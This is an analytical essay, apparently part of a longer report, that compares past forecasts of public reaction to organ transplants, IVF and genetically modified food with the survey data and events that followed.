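The United States has the longest series of surveys. Most of the figures below come from the *2012 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Behaviors* (2013) and the *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025), both from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees transplantation. The 28% and 53% figures are from American City & County's *U.S. Public Is Taking Action to Support Organ Donation*.

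| Year | Support organ donation | Say they have agreed to donate | Form of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 93.5% | 28% | Driver's licence or donor card |
| 2005 | 92.9% | 53% | Driver's licence or donor card |
| 2012 | 94.9% | 60.1% | Driver's licence |
| 2025 | 92.7% | 53.8% | "Signed up to be an organ donor" |

Support for organ donation barely changed over twelve years, while the share of people who had agreed to donate almost doubled. A forecaster who tracked only support would have missed that increase, and one who used the 93.5% support figure to predict registration would have overestimated it by 65 percentage points.

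The apparent fall after 2012 may not be real, because the question changed and most respondents in 2025 answered online rather than by telephone. Only 2.9% of the people approached by telephone took part, and those who agreed to a survey about organ donation may be unusually supportive of it. Another survey, the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' *Public Attitudes Toward Organ Donation and the U.S. Transplantation System*, put registration at 58% in August 2025.

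Inertia accounts for some of the gap between support and registration. In HRSA's 2025 survey, about 47% of those who had not signed up wanted their organs donated, and of these, 65% were willing to register. If all of these willing people, roughly one American adult in seven, signed up, the total would reach about 68%, still far below the level of support. When HRSA asked willing people why they hadn't signed up, the most common reasons were their health and a need for more information. But 16% were afraid that doctors would not treat them if they were in serious medical need, the same fear that the 1968 bumper sticker joked about.

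Support for donation can also be high without much confidence in the diagnosis of death. Between 2005 and 2012, the share of Americans who strongly disagreed that a brain-dead person can recover fell from 45% to 34%, while the share who strongly supported donation rose from 39% to 49%.

England has a similar gap. *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* found that about 80% of people there supported donation between 2015 and 2022, but only 56% on average were willing to give some or all of their own organs. Support for donation stayed about the same after England switched in 2020 to a system that presumes consent unless a person opts out. Dukeminier wanted a similar system for America in 1970. Americans remain split over the idea, with 53% saying they would support it and 37% saying they would opt out. They have become much more open to payment.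 The share who said it would make them more likely to donate their own organs rose from 12% in 1993 to 41% in 2025.

### Losing trust again

In October 1980 the BBC programme *Panorama* asked whether transplant donors were really dead, and featured American patients who had recovered after doctors supposedly thought them brain-dead. British doctors protested that these patients would never have met the British criteria. Kidney donations fell in the following months, and transplant teams blamed the broadcast. Britain had accepted brain death only four years earlier, and its new heart transplant programme depended on it.

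Some feared losses of trust did not occur. In 1993 the governor of Pennsylvania, Robert Casey, received a heart and liver, and critics alleged that he had been given preference. *Options for Increasing Organ Donation* describes a fear that such doubts would make the public less willing to donate. By 2005 support for donation was within one point of its 1993 level, and far more people had given permission for their organs to be donated. The Casey affair may have reduced donations in Pennsylvania for a time, but national surveys twelve years apart could not detect that.

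A more serious test came in July 2025, when news outlets covered a federal review of 351 cases in which an organisation serving Kentucky had begun the process of obtaining organs but not completed it. Investigators found concerning features in 103 cases, and at least 28 patients who may not have been dead when the process began. According to the Associated Press, about 170 people a day removed themselves from the national donor register in the week after the coverage, ten times as many as in the same week of 2024.

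Although the rate of leaving jumped, the number of donors changed little. A full year at that rate would have removed about 62,000 people, and Sadler and Sadler put the number of registered Americans at more than 141 million in 2018. The count left out people who withdrew through state registers. It also could not include later refusals by relatives in hospital, which may matter more.

HRSA finished its latest survey five months before the Kentucky findings made the news. ASTS surveyed Americans a month after the news broke and found that 55% mostly or completely trusted the transplant system. There is no earlier result from the same question, so the figure can't show whether trust fell. The more informative result is that 58% had not heard any recent news about transplantation, so most people had apparently missed the Kentucky findings.

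### Pig organs

Because of the shortage, surgeons have returned to transplanting animal organs, as Dukeminier expected they would once they could control rejection. In January 2022 a team in Maryland gave David Bennett the heart of a genetically modified pig, and he lived for two months. In 2025 a man in New Hampshire lived for 271 days with a pig's kidney, and American regulators allowed the first formal trials.

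Few forecasters in 1968 said much about how people would feel about organ transplants. De Bakey preferred mechanical hearts partly because they would avoid many of the moral and legal difficulties of using human ones. Medawar, who was sure that the desire to live would settle the matter, complained at the New York congress that injecting patients with a drug made from horse serum "violates our sense of the fitness of things". His reaction would have been a poor forecast of patients' reactions, since they went on accepting such drugs for decades.

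In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans thought it appropriate to engineer animals to grow organs for people, while 41% thought it went too far. Most people's answers are still hypothetical, since the ASTS survey found that about a third of Americans or fewer had heard of animal-to-human transplants. Animal-rights groups have objected but have not stopped the trials. So far there is some evidence on approval and legal permission, but hardly any on uptake, because doctors have offered these organs to so few people.

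### How the forecasts did

None of the forecasters gave a probability and hardly any gave a date, so Brier scores are impossible. The verdicts below are rougher.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy, 1968: parts of the public will take a while to persuade | Approval | Right, but too vague to fail |
| Lederberg, 1968: attitudes will keep changing | Approval | Right for Denmark; American support has hardly moved since 1993 |
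| De Bakey, 1968: several thousand heart donors for several hundred thousand patients | Uptake | Right about donors: American surgeons now transplant about 4,500 hearts a year |
| Medawar, 1968: transplants will become routine because people want to live | Uptake | Right about patients, but no guide to donors |
| Dukeminier, 1970: donation laws will not supply enough organs | Uptake | Right: over 103,000 Americans were waiting in October 2024 |
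| Calne, 1970s: requests for hearts will reduce kidney donations | Uptake | Plausible after 1969, but surgeons now routinely take both from one donor |
| Critics in the 1990s: doubts about fairness will reduce willingness to donate | Approval and uptake | Wrong for the United States as a whole by 2005 |
| De Bakey, 1968: outsiders will impose restrictions if doctors do not resolve the issues | Legal permission | Mixed: British officials declared a moratorium in 1973, but surgeons had already stopped; American states made donation easier |
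| Barnard, 1968: a commission will leave American surgeons behind | Legal permission | Untested, because Congress never created Mondale's commission |

Medawar erred by overlooking donors. Patients accept transplants because they want to stay alive, but donors have to agree to something that will not keep them alive and that they may suspect will shorten their lives. De Bakey and Dukeminier did better because they considered donors as well as patients.

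Nobody in the table clearly forecast organised opposition. No lasting mass movement against transplantation appeared in the United States or Britain, where the most effective resistance came from doctors and officials. Japan came closest to such a movement, with a criminal complaint against Wada and years of campaigning by doctors and lawyers who rejected brain death.

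## In vitro fertilisation: what was predicted before 1978 and what followed

People had nine years' notice of IVF, whereas most had not heard of heart transplants before surgeons performed the first one. In 1969 Robert Edwards, a physiologist at Cambridge, and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs in a dish. He and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, spent most of the next decade trying to turn such embryos into pregnancies. Their first success, Louise Brown, was born on 25 July 1978. During those years scientists and ethicists published a good deal about where the work would lead. Later writers have remembered most of it as a failed prediction of public horror, although very little of it was about the public.

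### What the forecasters said

James Watson made the most exact forecast. He presented *Potential Consequences of Experimentation with Human Eggs* (1971) to a House of Representatives panel on 28 January 1971, and the Atlantic printed a version in May as *Moving Toward the Clonal Man* (1971). He expected laboratory methods for handling human eggs to be "general medical practice" in many large countries within ten to twenty years, by 1991 at the latest. He thought the situation would then be ripe for extensive efforts at human cloning, legal or illegal. His forecast concerned the technology and its uptake.

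The origin of Watson's more famous line, that all hell would break loose, is less certain. Khan reproduces an account in which he said it to a congressional committee in 1974. But the testimony on human eggs in Watson's archive dates from 1971, and Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* quoted his phrase "all sorts of bad scenarios" in 1978 without saying where he had used it. A later writer may have misdated the 1971 hearing, or Watson may have testified twice. The Atlantic article is better evidence of what he expected, because its date and wording are certain.

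In "Egg Transplants: Not the End of the World", published in the Washington Post on 20 June 1971, Joshua Lederberg replied that lawmakers had more urgent dangers to deal with. His argument was about priorities, although the headline looks like a successful forecast. The dangers he had in mind included drugs, food additives and pollutants that nobody had tested for genetic damage, as the Congressional Research Service recorded the following year.

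Leon Kass, a biologist and physician who later became a prominent bioethicist, published the most careful objection in November 1971. He argued that an untested procedure would expose the future child to unknown hazards without its consent. A doctor can normally justify an untested treatment because the patient is ill and may benefit, but a child who does not yet exist has no illness, and the benefit goes to the parents. Kass concluded that nobody could ethically choose such hazards for a child while also choosing to give it life, and he called for a moratorium until researchers could show that the procedure was safe.

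One reply to Kass is that the child has no complaint, since without IVF it would never have lived. Kass answered that if a doctor deliberately irradiated sperm before using it for artificial insemination, most people would say the resulting child had been wronged, even though it would not otherwise have existed. He also accepted an awkward consequence of his view, that couples in which both partners carry the same severe recessive disease should adopt instead of conceiving. People can dispute this argument, but they can't refute it with an opinion poll.

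Near the end of the essay, Kass predicted that if doctors failed to regulate themselves, society would respond with "more sweeping, immoderate and throttling controls". He asked readers to imagine how people would respond if the first baby born through IVF were "a monster". The baby was healthy, so this part of the forecast was never tested.

Here are the best-known statements, sorted by what kind of claim each one was:

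| Statement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Watson, 1971: routine use in many countries within ten to twenty years, then efforts at cloning | Technology and uptake |
| Lederberg, 1971: lawmakers have more urgent dangers to deal with | Judgement about priorities |
| Kass, 1971: it is wrong to impose unknown hazards on a future child | Moral argument |
| Kass, 1971: a deformed first baby would lead to harsh controls | Conditional forecast of public reaction |
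| Kass, 1972: "if we come to see ourselves as meat, then meat we shall become" | Moral argument, with a loose forecast about culture |
| *Nova*, a British magazine, 1972: test-tube babies are the biggest threat since the atom bomb | Warning, with no forecast of public reaction |
| Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, 1972: parents may choose embryos by sex or health, use donor eggs and hire surrogate mothers, and cloned people may follow | Technology and uptake |
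| Watson, supposedly 1974: "All hell will break loose, politically and morally" | Forecast of public reaction, with no date or measurable event |
| Pierre Soupart, an American IVF researcher, after the first birth: IVF will be unremarkable by the time Louise Brown is 15 | Forecast of public reaction, due in July 1993 |

Soupart's is the only unconditional forecast of public reaction with a deadline. He was not neutral, since his own application for a federal grant to study IVF was stalled in Washington at the time. The word "unremarkable" is vague, but his forecast clearly conflicts with any prediction of lasting revulsion.

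### Was the public horrified?

The usual account is that IVF horrified people until they saw a healthy baby. In Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, the science writer Ronald Bailey describes a revulsion among politicians and the public that "swiftly gave way to approval". Henig (2003), in *Pandora's Baby*, recalls that "in prospect, people were horrified by it". The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian campaign group, describes the first public reaction as "fascination and approval" and accuses people who give the usual account of trying to rewrite history.

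The argument is really about later technologies. Bailey expects most people to accept a healthy human clone, and eventually genetic enhancement, just as they accepted IVF. The Center opposes both, so it has a reason to deny that the public ever changed its mind about IVF. The evidence on IVF is good enough to correct both sides, though it doesn't settle whether cloning followed the same path.

Some of the disagreement is only about dates. The Center describes the months after Louise Brown's birth, while Bailey and Henig place the horror before it. Bailey and Henig have plenty of evidence that prominent people were alarmed. Bailey quotes the biochemist Joseph Goldstein's joke that an "unlikely trinity" of the press, the pope and Nobel laureates attacked Edwards and Steptoe, a list that does not include the general public.

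Bernard Barber, a sociologist who followed the early debate over IVF, thought most people had barely noticed it. He said that the concern of the early 1970s "remained limited to small and knowledgeable elites". His testimony appears in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a volume of papers for the board, which advised the American health department. Even the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, published no article on human IVF from its founding in 1970 until the first IVF birth in 1978.

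The main evidence of wider hostility is a 1969 Harris poll in which, according to Reason, a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". The poll was hypothetical, since the technology did not yet exist, and its wording encouraged a theological answer. A person can believe that a procedure offends God and still think the law should let infertile couples use it. Some respondents may also have taken "test-tube babies" to mean something other than IVF, such as children grown in a laboratory for nine months.

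A small 1974 poll hints that some people took "test tube babies" to mean something other than plain IVF. The poll, reproduced by Science in Christian Perspective, asked readers of a journal for Christian scientists to rate practices from 1 (rarely ethical) to 4 (always ethical). Developing "human life outside of the uterine environment (test tube babies)" averaged only 1.15. Choosing one of several fertilised eggs and destroying the others averaged 1.22, and having an unmarried woman carry a married couple's embryo averaged 1.31. Both practices require IVF and add another moral problem, so readers who understood "test tube babies" as plain IVF should have rated it higher. The differences are small enough to be chance, and fewer than about a hundred readers replied. Still, it would be unwise to treat answers about test-tube babies before 1978 as answers about the treatment Lesley Brown received.

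### Two polls in one week

Harris and Gallup both surveyed Americans in the second week after the birth. Harris telephoned 1,501 women between 4 and 6 August 1978 for *Parents* magazine. The Ethics Advisory Board reprinted a summary, which contains much more than the headline that a majority of women approved:

| Question to American women, August 1978 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of the procedure? | 52% | 24% |
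| Should married couples who cannot otherwise have children be able to use it? | 85% | not given |
| Should infertile unmarried couples who live together be able to use it? | 21% | not given |
| Should lesbians or homosexuals be able to use it? | 11% | not given |
| Should it be prohibited until further tests show its effect on birth defects? | 63% | 24% |
| Should doctors be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one? | 45% | 40% |
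| Should federal money pay for more research? | 42% | 50% |
| Would you consider it if you could not have a baby? | 48% | 44% |

The first two answers differ by 33 percentage points, although the same women gave them in the same interview. The second question mentioned a married couple with no other way to have a child, which won over most of the undecided and many who disapproved. The 1969 question about God's will differed in wording from the 1978 questions at least as much as these two differ from each other. The apparent reversal between 1969 and 1978 could therefore come entirely from the wording, but nobody can tell from these polls whether it does, because Harris did not repeat the 1969 question.

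The women's approval was also heavily conditional. If 85% wanted IVF to be available to infertile married couples and 63% wanted to prohibit it until after more tests, at least 48% must have held both views, liking the purpose of IVF but not yet trusting the procedure. When Harris asked the women which they would prefer for themselves, 57% chose adoption and 21% chose IVF.

Gallup interviewed men as well, from 4 to 7 August. Its published table shows 60% in favour, 27% opposed (Kiefer gives 28%) and 13% undecided. Interviewers first explained that the doctor had fertilised the woman's egg with her husband's sperm and that the embryo grew inside her "and was born like other babies". They then said that some people opposed the operation because it was "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child they could not otherwise have, and asked respondents which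 view was closer to their own.

This wording favoured IVF. It presented the procedure as a couple's only chance of a child, and the only argument it gave against it was a vague one about nature. It left out objections to discarding embryos and fears for the child's health. When Harris asked women who disapproved why they did, 47% called the procedure unnatural, but 30% gave moral or religious reasons and others mentioned the risks.

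In Gallup's poll, the effect of the wording is also hard to separate from the effect of the birth, because interviewers told respondents that the baby had been born normally, and 93% had already heard about her. To measure how much the birth changed opinion, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question before and after it, and nobody seems to have done so.

The first IVF birth probably did help public acceptance. In July 1978 a New York jury was hearing the case of Doris Del Zio. A senior doctor had stopped her IVF attempt in 1973 by removing the embryo from its incubator, and his lawyers argued that the attempt might have ended in a "monster birth". A photograph of a healthy baby was a good answer to such fears. But one healthy baby was weak evidence that IVF was safe. Even if IVF had caused serious defects in one child in five, the first baby would have had an 80% chance of being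 healthy. The 63% of women who wanted more tests were therefore being sensible.

Gallup believed understanding was the key to people's attitudes, because 75% of those who could explain the procedure favoured it, compared with 53% of those who could not. But the people who could explain it were also richer and better educated, and Gallup did not separate these effects. Support was 74% among people who had been to college and 30% among those who had only been to grade school, and 71% among people under 30 and 47% among those 50 or over. Religion mattered less than a forecaster might have expected. Catholics favoured IVF by 56% to 32% even though their church condemned it, though people who had been to church in the past week split 44% to 44% on whether they would use it.

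Gallup then announced that most Americans would approve if the government funded IVF research. It had not asked about funding, and had inferred this support from approval of the treatment. Harris did ask about funding that same week, and women opposed it by 50% to 42%, so Gallup's forecast was wrong at least among women.

### The birth in the newspapers

Dow (2018), in *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, examined more than 140 articles published in British national dailies in 1978 and found the coverage largely positive. Reporters presented Lesley and John Brown as a shy, hard-working couple from Bristol who had been trying for a child for many years. They wrote about John's tears and Lesley's determination, and gave little space to ethical questions. The questions they did raise mostly concerned family life and the conduct of doctors and journalists, and rarely the status of the embryo.

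The *Daily Mail* had a financial interest in this version of events because it held exclusive British rights to the Browns' story, but its rivals gave much the same account. *'The men who made the breakthrough'* (Dow, 2017) notes that when newspapers did call the technique controversial, they seldom said who objected or why. They preferred to celebrate a British triumph over American science in a year of strikes and economic gloom. The vicar of Oldham and the Queen's gynaecologist both approved. A documentary about the birth aired in prime time on British television, and when it reached New York the following year, the *New York Times* dismissed the moral controversy as baseless, according to *Looking into the Test Tube*.

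Dow argues that this coverage helped make IVF seem normal by tying it to an ordinary married couple. This is plausible, especially as Harris found that marriage made so much difference to American women. But newspaper articles show what editors thought would sell, and Dow did not measure what readers believed before or after reading them. Dow also describes public disquiet in other countries, particularly the United States.

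The Center for Genetics and Society is therefore right that approval came first, if "first" means the first time pollsters asked about a real IVF baby. Bailey and Henig are right about the earlier fear, but they have good evidence of it only among scientists, churchmen, politicians and writers. They present the alarm of these groups before the birth and the approval of ordinary Americans after it as a single public changing its mind.

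### Approval, clinics and law after 1978

Australia has the best record of public opinion after 1978. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports fourteen national surveys, each of about 1,000 people, on whether they approved of IVF for "helping married couples who can't have children". Approval was 77% in July 1981, the year Australian doctors delivered a series of IVF babies. It fell by about eight points in the following year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, and averaged 75% in the surveys from 1982 to 1997. By November 2001 it had reached 86%.

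Approval rose nine points over two decades, from a high starting point. Opinion changed much more about people whom the original question left out. Between 1993 and 2000, approval of donor sperm rose from 18% to 38% for single women and from 7% to 31% for lesbian women. Approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993. Paid surrogacy was an exception. In 1982, 32% of Australians approved of surrogacy in general. In 1993, 30% approved of it when the mother was paid and 53% when she was not. A forecast that people would get used to everything connected with IVF would have been wrong about paid surrogacy. Several of the researchers were IVF doctors, but an outside polling company did the interviews, and the paper also reports the less favourable results.

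Uptake also grew steadily. By 1983 IVF babies had been born in Australia, the United States, France, West Germany, Sweden and Japan, among other countries, and by 1991 the treatment was routine in much of the rich world. Watson's estimate of ten to twenty years was excellent. It was much better than the estimate in a Reuters report of March 1970 that the first birth might come that year. Kass criticised that report for raising false hopes. Henig quotes Watson's estimate and then says his predictions turned out to be wrong, which is fair to the "bad scenarios" but not to this estimate.

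Soupart's forecast also held up well. By July 1993, when Louise Brown turned 15, doctors had delivered tens of thousands of IVF babies, and an ordinary IVF birth was no longer news. He would have been wrong about some uses of IVF, since only 7% of Australians that year approved of donor sperm for lesbian women.

Britain took longer to settle the law on IVF than to accept the treatment. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry, which reported in 1984. The committee accepted IVF as a treatment for infertility but wanted a statutory authority to license every clinic and laboratory that used human embryos. It recommended that scientists be allowed to study an embryo for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. It also recommended a ban on commercial surrogacy agencies, which Parliament passed in 1985.

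In the same year, a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote but ran out of time. The dispute over research continued for the rest of the decade, but few politicians proposed banning IVF itself. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 adopted the committee's main proposals, and the new regulator began work in 1991.

Regulation can't explain the early approval of IVF. The newspapers were friendly in 1978, four years before there was a committee, and Australians approved of IVF before most of their states had any law on it. This weakens the case that Britain avoided an uproar because the government dealt with the causes in time by creating Warnock's regulator, which would be an example of what Iklé called a guiding prediction, a warning that fails because people act on it. The 1990 Act more likely kept the argument about embryos from later becoming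 an argument about treatment, as it roughly did in the United States.

American politicians did much less. From 1975 the federal health department could not fund research on human IVF unless the Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board's report describes eleven public hearings and more than 2,000 letters, postcards and formal statements. In May 1979 the board judged such research ethically acceptable under certain conditions. The department never acted on the advice and let the board lapse in 1980, so the rule effectively banned funding until Congress removed it in 1993. Since 1996 Congress has refused to fund any research that creates or destroys human embryos.

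Private clinics still grew quickly, without federal money and with little federal regulation, and patients mostly paid for their own treatment. A 1978 forecast of hostility from the federal government would have been right, and so would a forecast of a thriving industry.

### The American dispute since 2024

On 16 February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos outside the womb counted as children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor. The ruling exposed clinics to lawsuits if embryos were destroyed, and several stopped treatment. Baptist News Global describes the ruling more loosely, as effectively outlawing IVF. Less than three weeks after the ruling, the state's Republican legislature passed a law protecting patients and clinics from liability.

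In June the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution against IVF as clinics usually practise it, because the process "routinely creates more embryos than can be reasonably implanted". The same month Senate Republicans blocked a Democratic bill to establish a national right to IVF.

Most Americans did not share the Baptists' view of IVF. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 82% called it morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying leftover frozen embryos, and 43% called that wrong. When Harris asked women a similar question in 1978, 45% would have let doctors discard extra embryos and 40% would not. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the results are close even though general approval of IVF rose a great deal over those 46 years. Anyone who read the full 1978 poll could have foreseen that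 opposition would come from concern about discarding embryos.

Fewer Americans have firm views on embryos than the Gallup figures suggest. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) surveyed 1,088 adults that June and let them answer that they neither favoured nor opposed a policy. A quarter favoured making it illegal to destroy embryos created through IVF, about a third were opposed, and four in ten took neither side. But 62% favoured protecting access to IVF, including 77% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, which makes the Alabama legislature's retreat easy to understand.

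National politicians have since competed to look helpful to patients. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order asking for ways to protect access to IVF and reduce its cost, and in October his administration announced cheaper fertility drugs and new guidance for employers who want to cover treatment. In January 2026 a California law began requiring large group health insurance plans to cover IVF. By then Congress had passed neither a national right to IVF nor a ban.

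Opponents of IVF have adapted to public opinion. Writing for Live Action, an anti-abortion group, Williams concedes in *Surveys show public's surprising feelings about IVF and natural fertility care* that surveys of about 3,000 people found wide support for IVF. But she argues that only a minority understand its risks or how little it is regulated, and that most people want better access to alternatives. Writers in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, object to the disposal of embryos, to donation for single and same-sex parents, and to the demand for "designer babies". Opponents don't need a majority to have an effect. In Alabama, clinics closed for a time after a sympathetic court applied an old statute in a case brought by a few bereaved couples.

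### What the critics got right

Gaylin's 1972 warnings about what IVF would make possible have held up better than most. Clinics were using donor eggs and surrogate mothers by the mid-1980s, and the first babies from embryos tested for genetic disease were born in 1990. The same tests can reveal an embryo's sex. Of the practices he feared, only human cloning has not happened. Henig points out that the critics who warned of a slippery slope had a case, since the later techniques all depended on first being able to fertilise a human egg in a dish.

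LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who reviewed the literature for the Ethics Advisory Board, drew up a longer list in 1979. It included choosing an embryo's sex, screening embryos for genetic disease, repairing their genes, creating human-animal hybrids, cloning, and growing a fetus entirely outside the womb. The first two are now ordinary clinical services in the United States. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and he later went to prison for it. Nobody has produced a child by any of the other three methods.

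One step on Gaylin's list did not automatically lead to the next. Governments often permitted one technique and forbade a closely related one. Britain, for instance, lets clinics test embryos for serious inherited disease but does not let parents choose a child's sex for social reasons. Several European countries ban surrogacy altogether, and the Australian polls found little support for paid surrogacy, so Reason oversimplifies when it claims that the public and policymakers have accepted everything on the list except cloning.

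Pressure for further steps has continued. Since 2019 American companies have offered to rank embryos by their estimated genetic risk of common diseases, and some now also offer estimates of height or intelligence. In 1978 Harris found that 69% of women would not have liked to pick their baby's characteristics, but 27% would, which was already a large enough minority to support a business.

Walters also identified a way to avoid much of the later dispute. He wrote that doctors would have far fewer embryos to discard if they fertilised only one egg at a time and froze the other eggs. But for decades eggs survived freezing badly while embryos survived it well, so clinics fertilised many eggs at once and stored the embryos. Egg freezing became reliable only in the 2000s. By then American clinics had hundreds of thousands of embryos in storage, and Alabama's clinics were taken to court over embryos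 like these. None of the forecasts in the table above anticipated this accumulation of embryos, which depended more on the chemistry of freezing than on anybody's moral beliefs.

Kass was also partly right about safety. Doctors went ahead without the thorough tests on primates that he wanted, and the first IVF monkey was born five years after Louise Brown. The most serious harm came from placing several embryos in the womb at once to improve the odds of pregnancy. In the late 1990s, more than a third of American IVF deliveries were of twins or more, who are much more likely than single babies to be born early and to have lasting disabilities. Clinics in many countries now usually transfer one embryo at a time.

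In 2002 Michèle Hansen and her colleagues in Western Australia reported that about 9% of IVF babies had a major birth defect by the age of one, compared with 4.2% of babies conceived naturally. Later studies generally found a smaller difference, some of which is due to the parents' infertility rather than the procedure. Researchers need to compare roughly 400 babies in each group to have a good chance of detecting even the gap Hansen found. Kass and many others had worried about a monstrous first baby, which everybody would have noticed at once. The actual risks were moderate and took more than twenty years and thousands of births to measure, and most people had made up their minds about IVF long before then.

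## Genetically modified food: different reactions in America and Europe

While Edwards and Steptoe were still trying to produce a pregnancy, other biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another. In July 1974 a group of leading American researchers, including James Watson, asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes for antibiotic resistance or cancer and escape from the laboratory. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with some lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

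Those fears were about microbes, but scientists also feared that the public would seek a legal ban. The first test came that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that it might produce an incurable disease or even a monster. The city council asked for a halt and appointed eight residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, to study the question. In January 1977 they unanimously advised letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

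Biologists still expected trouble from politicians. In June 1977, 137 of them warned Congress in an open letter that needlessly strict laws would deny society the benefits of the research. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. The letter may have helped defeat them, so this is another warning whose accuracy is hard to judge. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

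### American polls, 1986 to 1997

Gene transfer became a public matter again when researchers wanted to take it outdoors. In 1982 they proposed to spray crops with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage, which, as the Office of Technology Assessment later noted, drew attention to ecological risks. This office, which advised Congress, hired the Harris polling company to survey 1,273 adults in October and November 1986, a few months before the first outdoor trials of engineered bacteria. The results appeared in the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987), subtitled *Public Perceptions of Biotechnology*:

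| Question to American adults, autumn 1986 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should small-scale experimental use outdoors be permitted? | 82% yes, 13% no |
| Would you favour a test of frost-preventing bacteria in your own community? | 53% in favour, 32% opposed, 14% don't care |
| Should commercial firms be permitted large-scale use if the environmental risk is very small? | 42% yes, 53% no |
| Would you approve an organism that raises farm output, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing some local species? | 55% yes |
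| And if the risk were "unknown, but very remote"? | 46% yes |
| If a federal agency said an organism was safe and a national environmental group said it was not, which would you believe? | 26% the agency, 63% the group |

The report's summary puts support for a local test at 63%, but the detailed results add up to 53%.

Moral disapproval was a poor guide to behaviour. Of the people who had heard of using genetic manipulation to create hybrid plants and animals, 24% thought it morally wrong. But 26% of those who knew about ordinary crossbreeding thought that was wrong too, and presumably few of them stopped eating crossbred crops such as wheat.

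The office made no firm prediction, though it warned that opinion could shift after a cataclysmic event. In its closing chapter, *The Future of Biotechnology*, it added that the public's readiness to side with environmental groups "could be a serious stumbling block in future debates". That describes Britain in 1999 quite well, although the survey respondents were American. Richard Godown, who ran an industry association, was more optimistic. He concluded from the survey, in *Public, Industry Agree on Biotech*, that "knowledge dispels concern".

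The survey's published tables do not cover whether people would buy or eat modified food. The sociologist Thomas Hoban addressed that question in February 1996 in *Trends in Consumer Acceptance and Awareness of Biotechnology*, which drew on four national surveys from 1992 to 1995. About two-thirds of Americans supported the use of biotechnology in farming and food, and 74% said they would be likely to buy produce modified to resist insects. Hoban concluded that food biotechnology "has not been (and never will be) an issue" for the vast majority of people.

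Hoban had some evidence from real markets. In 1994 American dairy farmers began injecting cows with bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone made by engineered bacteria that raises milk output. Activists campaigned against it, but people kept drinking as much milk as before. Most of his evidence, however, came from polls that asked hypothetical questions. Food industry groups had commissioned three of the four surveys, and the question about insect-resistant produce mentioned that it would need less pesticide. Only about a third of respondents had heard much about biotechnology. Hoban took this to mean they did not care, but it could equally mean they had not yet formed an opinion. He did warn that mass media stories could change attitudes.

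Hoban's 1997 international comparison in *Nature Biotechnology* found wide differences between countries. The philosopher Paul Thompson cited it for the point that many Americans misunderstood the words in the poll questions. Some thought that hybrid corn and hothouse tomatoes were genetically engineered. Thompson concluded in *Have Americans Accepted Food Biotechnology?* (1998) that such polls gave very little basis for predicting a backlash.

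### Tomatoes and soybeans

The first genetically modified (GM) whole food sold in America was the Flavr Savr, a slow-softening tomato from the Californian company Calgene. The Food and Drug Administration cleared it in May 1994, and Calgene told shoppers it was genetically modified. According to Hoban, shoppers received it very well despite its premium price. It left the market within about three years because it cost too much to grow and ship, not because the public rejected it.

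British shoppers were just as relaxed at first. In February 1996 the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled as such and cost less per gram than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans in three years. Nettleton (1999), who took the industry's side, recalled that the purée had sold briskly at Sainsbury's, although the chain had by then renounced GM food.

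The soybeans that arrived later in 1996 had been engineered by Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. The change helped farmers, but shoppers could not see or taste it, and it saved them no money. American traders mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, and soya went into a large share of the processed food in British supermarkets. When the European Commission authorised imports in April 1996, it required no label because it saw no safety reason for one. It had in effect forecast that shoppers would care about safety but not about how a plant was bred.

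Monsanto seems to have assumed the same. A writer for The Conversation recalls asking a Monsanto employee in 1996 or 1997 why the company let people vilify it. The employee replied, "It never occurred to us that anybody would be interested in plant breeding." This is one remark, remembered many years later, but it agrees with *Monsanto Europe*, a business-school case study in which Gorman, Nieusma and colleagues (2004) write that the company did not anticipate the resistance and that its officials eventually admitted their mistakes.

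There were warning signs by November, when In These Times (1996), an American magazine, reported that 85% of Europeans would avoid modified food if given the choice. The trade association EuroCommerce was already demanding that exporters label the new soybeans and keep them separate, and Unilever's German unit had cancelled its orders of American soybeans for the year. The 85% figure was a bad guide to how people would treat a cheap, labelled purée, but a much better forecast of political trouble over unlabelled soya than Monsanto's expectation.

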